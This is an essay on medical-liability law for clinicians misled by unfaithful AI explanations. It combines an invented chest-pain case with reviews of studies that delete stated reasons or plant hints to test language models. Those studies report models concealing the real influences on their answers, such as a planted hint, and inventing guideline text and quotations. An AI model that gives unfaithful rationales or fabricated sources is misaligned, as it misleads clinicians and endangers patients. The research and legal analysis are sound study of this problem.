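# Who is liable when a clinician acts on a misleading AI explanation

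## The parties, the legal claims and the misleading rationale

Hospitals and clinics use a growing number of artificial intelligence (AI) tools that advise clinicians, for example by reading scans, estimating a patient's risk or suggesting a drug and dose. Many also display a rationale, meaning the stated reasons for the advice, as text, a list of factors or a highlighted patch of an image. A rationale is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. An unfaithful rationale can still sound right, and the advice it accompanies can still be correct.

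If a clinician relies on a misleading rationale and a patient is hurt, the patient might seek compensation from the clinician, the deployer (the hospital, clinic or health system that chose the AI tool) or the developer (the company that built and sold it). American courts would decide such a claim mostly under state law, using rules they developed for drugs, devices and older software.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the department's AI tool rates him as low risk for a heart attack. The screen gives two reasons, a normal ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a normal blood test. Both results are real, but the rating wasn't based on them. It depended on an old note in his record containing the word "anxiety". Without that note, the tool would rate him as high risk. The physician reads the two reasons, confirms that both results are normal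 and sends the man home, where he has a heart attack.

The example is invented, but physicians already worry about similar cases. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, raised the possibility that an AI system could make a plausible recommendation from an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results. The physician may be unable to verify those inputs (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

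### Three faults in a rationale

A rationale can state something false. If the man's ECG were abnormal but the screen showed "normal ECG", the physician would find the error by opening the tracing. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) describes an invented case of this kind involving a large language model, a type of AI that generates text. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kilograms and has a raised creatinine level, a sign of weak kidneys. Any two of those facts would call for half the usual dose of the blood thinner apixaban. The model extracts all three correctly but recommends the full dose, supporting it with guideline language that does not exist. A hurried physician approves the order, and the patient bleeds badly enough to need intensive care. In another of Xu's cases, a sepsis alert cites a lactate level rising from 2.1 to 3.8 over six hours, but the record contains no such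 values.

A rationale can also omit a fact about the patient that should have been decisive. Suppose the normal ECG and blood test did produce the low rating, but the man had received a coronary stent a year earlier and the tool did not use that information. The rationale is faithful, because it lists what the tool used, but it is also dangerous. A physician can catch the omission by reading the chart or asking the man about his history.

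In the original example, the rationale is unfaithful. Both reasons are true, and nothing in the chart contradicts them. One could also call this an omission, but the missing fact is about how the software reached its rating, which depended on the anxiety note. The physician could read the entire record, including that note, and not know that it had affected the rating. To find out, the physician would have to run the tool again without the note, and there is seldom the time or access to do that in a busy emergency department.

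Language models make the problem worse because their explanations are so fluent. Xu argues that the reasons a model writes after the fact are further outputs of the same model, as open to error as the first, rather than its actual reasoning. Xu also points to citations that look sound because the source exists, even though it does not support the claim. A clinician would have to open every cited source to notice the mismatch.

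### Why faithfulness matters when the advice does the harm

An obvious objection is that a court has no reason to care where the rating came from. The wrong rating hurt the man, and he might have gone home even if the screen had shown it without any reasons. If the advice is good, an unfaithful rationale injures nobody, so there is nothing to claim for.

A misleading explanation matters legally because a physician checks the rating before discharging the patient, and the legal arrangement depends on that check. Developers depend on it too. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests that companies could reduce their litigation risk by making clear in marketing and training that their tools are an adjunct to independent medical decision-making. But physicians need accurate information about the basis for a rating to judge it independently.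 Had the screen shown "old note: anxiety" as the main reason, a competent physician would probably have given the rating little weight, since an old mention of anxiety is very weak evidence about today's chest pain. Instead the physician checked two results that had not driven the rating, and because both were normal, the rating looked better supported than it was.

This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The physician in the example did check, and more checks of the same kind, such as repeating the ECG reading or confirming the laboratory value, would not have exposed the problem.

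Still, the rationale's unfaithfulness matters legally only if the physician was in real doubt and the rating, with its reassuring reasons, settled it. A normal ECG and a normal blood test are respectable reasons for thinking a patient is at low risk, however the tool used them. If this physician would have discharged the man without any software, the unfaithful rationale changed nothing. An expert witness might also testify that one normal ECG and one normal blood test do not rule out a heart attack, and that any competent physician would have kept the man for repeat tests. In that case the physician is at fault however the tool reached its answer.

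### The claim against each defendant

Most claims of this kind start from negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling short of reasonable care, that the patient suffered actual harm, and that the breach caused it. Each element must be more likely true than not.

The claim against the physician is malpractice, which is negligence by a health professional. Duty and damage are easy to establish, since physicians owe their patients a duty of care and a heart attack is plainly damage. The dispute is about breach and causation. A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same specialty would have done with the same resources. To prove causation, the patient must show that he would have fared better with proper care and that the breach was a proximate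 cause, meaning one close enough to the injury for the law to attach liability to it.

The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own. Many American hospital physicians are independent contractors, though, and then the patient usually has to show that the hospital presented the physician as its own. The hospital itself can be negligent if, for example, it bought the tool without asking how it had been validated, or kept using it after staff reported bad ratings. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants hospitals and health systems to bear responsibility when they require physicians to use a particular AI product and it leads to harmful errors.

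The patient can sue the developer for negligence, but the more distinctive claim is product liability, a seller's liability for injury from a defective product. In its classic form this liability is strict, which means the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, applies the rule even to a seller who took all possible care. In a negligence trial over the chest-pain tool, the developer could defend itself by showing how thoroughly it had tested the software. Under strict liability, thorough testing would not be a defense if the patient proved that a defect in the software caused the injury.

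A defect can lie in manufacture, design or warnings. The patient in the example could argue that the design is defective because the tool lets one stale word outweigh current results and then displays other reasons for its output. He could also bring a claim for failure to warn, arguing that the developer knew or should have known that its rationales were unreliable and did not tell users. Because a warning claim depends on what the developer knew or should have known, it is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. For prescription drugs and devices, the learned intermediary rule makes the clinician the person to warn.

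Patients have found it hard to use product liability against developers. Hogan Lovells notes that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it serves as an advisory tool. An emergency department tool that only advises fits that description. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a policy brief by Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, adds that most states require the patient to show a reasonable, safer alternative design and a foreseeable injury. Both are difficult to prove when the patient cannot see how the system works. For some medical devices, federal law also displaces state injury claims, an effect known as preemption.

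These claims rest on different grounds, so a patient can win one and lose another. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, argues that courts should assess product defect, organisational failure and professional fault separately, even when all three contributed to one injury. If a jury finds more than one defendant liable, in many states it assigns each a percentage of the fault, and each pays that share of the damages. In other states, the patient may collect the full damages from any one defendant, who must then pursue the others for their shares.

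### How claims end before trial

Many lawsuits never reach a jury. A judge can grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, when the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters and the law favours one side. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a Pennsylvania case, a surgical robot displayed error messages during an operation, nobody could get it working, and the surgeon finished with laparoscopic instruments. A federal appeals court upheld summary judgment for the defendants in 2010 because evidence of a malfunction did not by itself show that the malfunction had caused the patient's injuries, as Kumar and Cornacchio (2026) recount in *AI in Healthcare*. The robot gave no advice or reasons, so the case applies here only by analogy. On that analogy, a patient who proved that a rationale was unfaithful would have proved a malfunction, but would still have to show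 that it led to the discharge.

The parties can also settle, usually for a payment, which leaves no ruling on who was right. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that an AI chatbot can count as a product in a design-defect claim. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) report in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review that holding.

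### How much case law there is

As of December 2026, no known court judgment depended on the rationale that an AI tool displayed to a clinician. It is unsettled whether an unfaithful rationale makes software defective and whether a physician may reasonably rely on such a rationale.

The surrounding case law is also thin. For the Stanford HAI brief, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injury from AI or other software, including some on software unrelated to health care. The claims generally concerned defects in software that manages care or resources, physicians' use of software in making care decisions, or malfunctions of software inside medical devices. The chest-pain case would belong in the second group. The count dates from February 2024, but more recent commentary from Hogan Lovells also finds little case law on duty, causation or the division of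 liability when patients claim injury from AI tools, and no clear framework for claims against developers.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what the AI systems they design, train and deploy do. That fits the litigation over chatbots better than it fits tools for clinicians. In July 2026, for instance, a Florida man named Scott Winters sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in the lung (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). Winters used the chatbot without a physician. When a physician uses an AI tool to treat a patient, the developer can point to the physician's judgment. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening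 tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

The closest pending cases involve TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Two patients who suffered strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. One of them, Erin Ralph, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Acclarent, the company that sold the system, denies the allegations in both suits, and its owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Both suits were still open in July 2026. A judgment would help settle how courts treat clinicians misinformed by software. It would not settle how they treat misleading rationales, because the complaint is that the display showed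 the wrong position, not that it gave a misleading reason.

England is at a similar stage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, has issued a legal statement on AI harms. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) interprets the statement as leaving in place the existing test for medical negligence, which is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did.

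The silence on rationales may exist partly because patients have no way of discovering an unfaithful one. The man with chest pain would see a chart in which the reasons match the results. To discover the anxiety note's role, his lawyers would need the tool and the record as they stood that day, and permission to experiment. Kumar and Cornacchio expect disputes over AI to require evidence about validation, design limits and warnings, which the manufacturer controls and the medical record does not contain. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, offers a partial remedy from English law, under which a court may draw an inference against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. A hospital or developer that kept no copy of the version behind the low rating would then risk the court assuming that the missing evidence favoured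 the patient.

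## Experiments on medical AI explanations and the clinicians who read them

An expert with access to the chest-pain tool and the man's record could test the rationale by changing the record and running the tool again. Researchers have begun to test language models this way on medical questions. Other researchers give clinicians AI advice, with or without explanations, and measure how well the clinicians diagnose. A patient's lawyer would want evidence from both kinds of study.

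### Deleting a stated reason

The main test deletes a stated reason and checks whether the output changes. On the chest-pain tool it would go like this:

1. Run the tool on the full record. It gives a low rating and displays two reasons, the normal ECG and the normal blood test.
2. Delete the ECG result and run the tool again. The rating stays low.
3. Put the ECG back, delete the blood test and run the tool again. The rating stays low.
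4. Delete both results. The rating still stays low, so neither displayed reason was driving it.
5. Put both back and delete the old note containing "anxiety". The rating jumps to high.

Step 4 covers the case in which either normal result alone would have been enough for a low rating. Deleting them one at a time would then have changed nothing, and a faithful rationale would have looked unfaithful. Step 5 is needed because the earlier steps can show that a rationale is bad but not what produced the rating. Nothing on the screen points to the anxiety note, so an expert might have to delete many entries before finding it.

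Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran the one-at-a-time version on six language models, using 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then deleted each concept in turn from the question and asked again. One question describes a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial features or the mother's substance use, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. They counted three of the five concepts as causal, for a score of 0.60.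 Two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are conclusions rather than findings about the baby, so it isn't clear what deleting them from the question involved.

Across the six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The figure ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The reasons given for correct answers were also less faithful than those given for wrong ones, with average scores of 0.212 and 0.398. Bolla and colleagues' explanation is that a model can reach the right answer by a learned shortcut and then give plausible clinical reasons for it.

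A more mundane explanation is that a question with a clear answer usually contains several clues, so a model can lose one and still get it right, whereas a model that is guessing may switch at almost any disturbance. Other results in the same paper fit this: scores were lowest on the easy questions, and answers that a model gave consistently scored lower than answers it gave inconsistently. A low score may therefore partly measure how secure the answer was, and a developer's expert witness would certainly argue this.

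*SAE-Audit* (2026) includes a control that helps with that problem. The study asked two language models for predictions about 250 clinical-trial protocols, such as whether the trial would be completed, with up to five quoted passages as evidence. The researchers deleted the quoted passages, then separately deleted random passages matched in number and length. They counted a rationale as faithful only if deleting the quoted passages changed the prediction more than deleting the random ones. For trial completion, both language models' rationales were less faithful than the explanations of a simpler predictor, which adds up weighted scores for concepts in the text and reports the five largest, so its stated reasons are part of its calculation. The researchers also could not find 16–19% of the language models' quotations anywhere in the protocols, an error that a reader could catch with a text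 search.

Bolla's study mostly tested models that anyone can download. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed commercial ones: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model answered 100 licensing-exam questions in up to five steps, supporting every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. It also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which is odd if the models relied on those steps to reach their answers. That comparison is fragile, though, because ChatGPT got 92 of the 100 questions right, leaving only eight wrong answers to correct, and the difference for the other two models could easily be chance.

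The two teams deleted different things, and the commercial models were more accurate overall, which by itself would make their answers less likely to change. The 10% and the 23.3% are therefore not evidence that commercial models are less faithful than open ones.

### Planting a cue

The reverse test adds something to the input and checks whether the rationale mentions it. For the chest-pain tool, an expert would take the record of a patient with a high rating, insert an old note containing "anxiety" and run the tool again. If the rating drops to low and the screen lists only a normal ECG and a normal blood test, the rationale has left out the only thing that changed. The test works even when several reasons support the same rating, because the expert knows what changed it. However, it can detect only the cues that someone thought to insert.

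Afolabi and colleagues added a hint at the end of the question, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. That may be unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions, but the explanations are more troubling. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's did in about half of the cases, though Claude followed the hint about as often as the others. A subtler cue, in which the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B, had almost no effect on the models' answers.

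Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used a much larger set of 8,627 questions and compared two kinds of cue: a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong answer, and a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. They then checked whether the answer shown to the user mentioned the cue on 1,153 of the questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after made-up evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Visible answer omitted the evidence | Visible answer omitted the assertion |
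|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the made-up evidence did, and it appeared less often in their visible answers. The chest-pain case is similar, because an old diagnosis in a chart is also a conclusion without supporting evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that clinicians copy diagnostic errors from one progress note to the next until the errors look like confirmed history. An assertion attributed to an authority moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong answer by 71 points, while the same assertion attributed to the patient moved it by only 4.

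Many language models also generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. The researchers could read the traces of two of their three models, and those traces left out the cue in only 2–19% of cases. When a second AI model checked the gpt-oss-120b traces for signs of outside influence, it detected 78% of the misled answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. It detected at most 32% from the visible answers. Both detection rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data.

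Companies that run the most advanced commercial models withhold the full trace, so a clinician would normally see only the answer, which is less informative than the trace. In a lawsuit, the trace, if anyone kept it, might belong to a third company that licensed its model to the developer of the clinical tool, rather than to the developer or the hospital.

### From exam questions to patient records

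Exam questions are a poor substitute for hospital charts. A question is about a paragraph long and nearly everything in it is relevant, whereas a chart may hold years of notes that repeat one another. Deleting the ECG result from a chart may therefore leave a line elsewhere saying that the heart tests were normal.

Multiple choice also makes the deletion test coarse, because the test only shows whether the answer changes. A reason that raised the model's confidence in its answer from 55% to 95% would count as having no effect. A tool that gives a numerical risk is easier to test properly, because the expert can see the number change.

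Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed methods for assessing six aspects of clinical reasoning and judged faithfulness the least covered. They identified one clinical study that deletes reasons, by Afolabi and colleagues. Bolla's study is a second, but it uses the same bank of exam questions. Jiang and colleagues found no version of the test for free-text answers based on a patient's records over time, a format much closer to how a hospital would use such a tool.

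All of these tests show how the model's outputs respond to changed inputs, but they do not trace the computation in between. That may be enough for a court, because a patient's claim would concern what the tool displayed and what made its rating change.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

In a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Accurate predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3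 percentage points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

The explanations were highlighted areas of an image. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is some reason to doubt that a faithful explanation would have helped the physician in the chest-pain case. The words "old note: anxiety" are much easier to interpret than a bright patch over a rib, but no trial described here has tested that kind of rationale.

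Automation bias can be very strong even in specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The study shows how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy, but the drop in everyday practice could be quite different.

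The closest experiment to the chest-pain case is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

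That gap is an average over all six cases. If the three error-free recommendations did no harm, the loss on the three flawed ones was about twice that gap. Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial didn't test whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Training had evidently not solved the problem, and practice may not. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a drug. All the patients responded equally, but the physicians had trouble learning this from outcomes that contradicted the classification.

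Lower trust does not reliably stop clinicians from accepting incorrect AI advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any quality, so how much clinicians rely on incorrect advice depends on who they are and what the task is.

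### Physicians and lay people in the dermatology study

The largest of the recent experiments supports a more hopeful view of physicians. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant judged 12 skin photographs with help from an AI classifier. Some saw only its diagnosis and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

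GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, generated those explanations after a separate classifier had made its prediction. The explanations had no link to how the classifier reached its output, so they are a fair stand-in for unfaithful rationales. In one case the classifier misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other.

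Lay people asked to tell melanomas from moles found written AI explanations persuasive. With these explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only the AI's diagnosis, it rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from the photograph, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which has some support, since 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. But without AI the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another suggested by the AI would also count as unaffected.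 That switch could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, because the two mistakes might lead to different treatments and injuries.

The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. When they saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation before forming their own view, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A hospital could require that order when it sets up a tool, although emergency department staff might resent the extra step.

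### Trials in which explanations helped

Explanations can also improve diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases under one of four conditions: no AI, a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

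Spitzer and colleagues believe that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when it was wrong. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as with the brief output (25.0–30.6%). With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice much more often (63.3–80.0%). When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors, which suggests that they were not relying very closely on the reasoning.

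Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but that excluded many of the cases in which AI help could make a difference.

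Explanations have produced only small gains elsewhere. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, they raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI but no explanations to 82.7%. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps brought them to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

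A warning about a specific answer may help clinicians more than a rationale does. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and a red, amber or green light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. However, the light indicates whether an answer is likely to be right, not whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited, so agreement between models is weak evidence that any model's explanation is faithful.

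### The experiments as evidence in court

The patient could use this research most easily in a failure-to-warn claim, to show that the danger was foreseeable. A leading medical journal reported in 2023 that clinicians follow biased AI advice even when an explanation exposes the bias. There is also published evidence that language models omit the real influences on their medical answers, but it is newer and narrower, so it would count for more in a case about a tool sold in 2027 than in one about a tool sold in 2024. A developer would reply that these studies did not test its product, and that the physicians in Xu's study resisted bad advice. Hospitals and physicians can read the same journals, so proof that the danger was well known could also count against them.

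The research also shows that testing is feasible. Afolabi and colleagues used paid access that any customer can buy, and their deletion test required at most 600 runs per model, 100 on the original questions and up to 500 with a step blanked out. A developer can do far more with its own system, and can also test how explanations affect clinicians. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons attached to it, without telling the clinicians. The cost of such testing across every product and update is a separate question.

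In states that require proof of a safer alternative design, a patient's expert might propose a tool like the simpler predictor in *SAE-Audit*, with the terms of its calculation displayed as its reasons. The expert would still have to show that such a tool could rate chest pain about as accurately as the one the clinician used.

Causation in the individual case is much harder to prove, because clinicians often make the same mistakes without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, physicians who saw an incorrect AI suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations. Physicians who did not see the suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 40.4%. The difference was not statistically significant. Even taken at face value, it would mean the AI accounted for only about 29% of the matching errors (16.5 of the 56.9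 percentage points), well short of the "more likely than not" standard.

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts have looked for at least a doubling of risk before accepting group statistics as proof of what harmed one person. By analogy, the Pakistani trial might meet that standard, since flawed recommendations raised the rate of wrong first-choice diagnoses from 9.5% to 23.9%. But that trial compared bad advice with good advice. A patient who blames the explanation in particular needs a comparison of the same bad advice with and without the explanation, and the evidence from clinicians that explanations add to the harm is weak. Explanations made no significant difference to the harm in Jabbour's trial, and Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with the brief output. On present evidence, the patient has a better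 case against the AI's wrong advice than against its explanation.

For the man with chest pain, an expert could rerun the preserved tool and prove that the anxiety note produced his low rating and that the displayed reasons did not. The physician's decision can't be rerun, so a court would need other evidence about whether those reasons settled the decision to send him home. That evidence could include the chart notes, the log of what the physician opened and for how long, and the physician's testimony, though a physician defending a malpractice claim has a motive to say that the displayed reasons were convincing.

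## The clinician's liability, tested on mock juries

The physician in the chest-pain case will want to argue that the screen showed two sound reasons for a low rating and that both were true. The strength of that defense depends on the standard of care, which American states define in two main ways.

### Custom and competence

Under the older test, physicians meet the standard of care by doing what others in their field customarily do. Few other defendants get this protection, since a jury in an ordinary negligence case can find that a whole industry has been careless. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives two traditional reasons for treating medicine differently: lay jurors can't easily judge medical practice, and physicians supposedly put patients ahead of profit when they settle on their methods. In 2017 Wisconsin's highest court showed how far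 this deference can extend when it affirmed a decision stating that customary care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

Under the newer test, a physician must do what a reasonable physician would have done, whether or not most physicians do it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, adopted a version of this test in 2024, in its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Courts often cite the institute's restatements but do not have to follow them. Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable circumstances. Jurors can consider custom as evidence, but it does not bind them. If a common practice falls below what physicians themselves regard as competent, a defendant can't avoid liability by showing that it is common.

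Physicians still set the standard of care, though. In *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case from Washington State, a 32-year-old woman went blind from glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely screen patients under 40, because the risk at that age was about one in 25,000, but the court found negligence anyway. The new restatement does not go that far, and its commentary describes *Helling* as anomalous, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025).

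Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the new test, thinks it changes less than it seems to. By 2000, roughly 40% of states used the language of reasonable care, and in many of the others trial judges let experts testify about what was acceptable instead of what was usual. As of March 2025, no reported court opinion had examined the new restatement. Under either test, expert witnesses normally have to tell the jury what the standard required.

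### The chest-pain case under each test

Under the custom test, an expert would describe what emergency physicians ordinarily do with a patient like this man. If most of them repeat the ECG and blood test after a few hours, the physician who sent him home early fell below the standard, whatever the screen showed. If most emergency departments began discharging patients based on a low rating, a physician who did so would be following custom, even if nobody had tested whether the displayed reasons were faithful. While such tools are new, there is no settled custom for using them, and the expert would probably rely on how physicians treat chest pain without AI.

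Under the competence test, the patient could challenge that future custom. His expert could argue that a competent physician would not treat two displayed reasons as proof of how the tool reached its rating, because published research shows language models leaving the real influences out of their answers. The physician could fairly reply that section 5 takes account of the state of medical knowledge and the resources available in the practice setting. Few emergency physicians follow research on language models, and this one had no practical way to rerun the tool without the anxiety note.

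A clinical guideline would be more useful to the defense than the tool's reasons. Under section 6 of the restatement, proof that a physician followed an authoritative guideline is enough to support a finding of proper care, although the jury may still find otherwise. The rule only helps physicians, since departing from a guideline does not establish a breach. A court seems unlikely to extend the same protection to software that merely quotes a guideline. In Xu's apixaban example, the quoted guideline language did not exist.

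### Whether a clinician must look behind the reasons

How thoroughly a clinician must check the AI's reasons probably depends on which checks were possible. A physician can open the ECG, look up a laboratory value or read a cited guideline. Skipping a check that takes a minute would be hard to defend when the drug is dangerous or the patient may be having a heart attack. But the physician had no way to check what role the anxiety note played, and a negligence standard can't sensibly demand a check that no competent physician could have made.

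That does not make it reasonable to rely on the reasons. Physicians rely on laboratory analysers whose workings they couldn't explain, and they can do so because laboratories monitor how often the results are wrong. Persuasive reasons on a screen don't replace that evidence. If the hospital had tested the tool on its own patients and found that very few of those rated low later had heart attacks, the physician could reasonably have given the rating some weight, and the displayed reasons would hardly have mattered. Without such testing, the physician's best argument is that the two normal results justified the discharge on their own, which would make the dispute about ordinary medicine.

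Berz, writing about English law, thinks a doctor has a duty to follow an AI tool only if the institution has endorsed it and the doctor has meaningful information about both the tool and the individual output. Superior average performance alone creates no such duty, in Berz's view, because the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably grasp and act on. Unfaithful rationales complicate this proposal. The two reasons on the chest-pain screen look exactly like the information about an individual output that Berz wants doctors to have, and the physician would have had no way to tell that they were unfaithful.

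English courts would start from *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997). In *Bolam*, a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. The doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they did. *Bolitho* added that the opinion must have a logical basis. A judge could therefore ask whether it is logical to assume, without any evidence, that the reason an AI displays is the real one. Berz also notes that English courts have found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests when the risk was small but the potential harm serious. That would help the man with chest pain, because a second blood test costs little and a missed heart attack can kill.

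### *Skounakis v. Sotillo*

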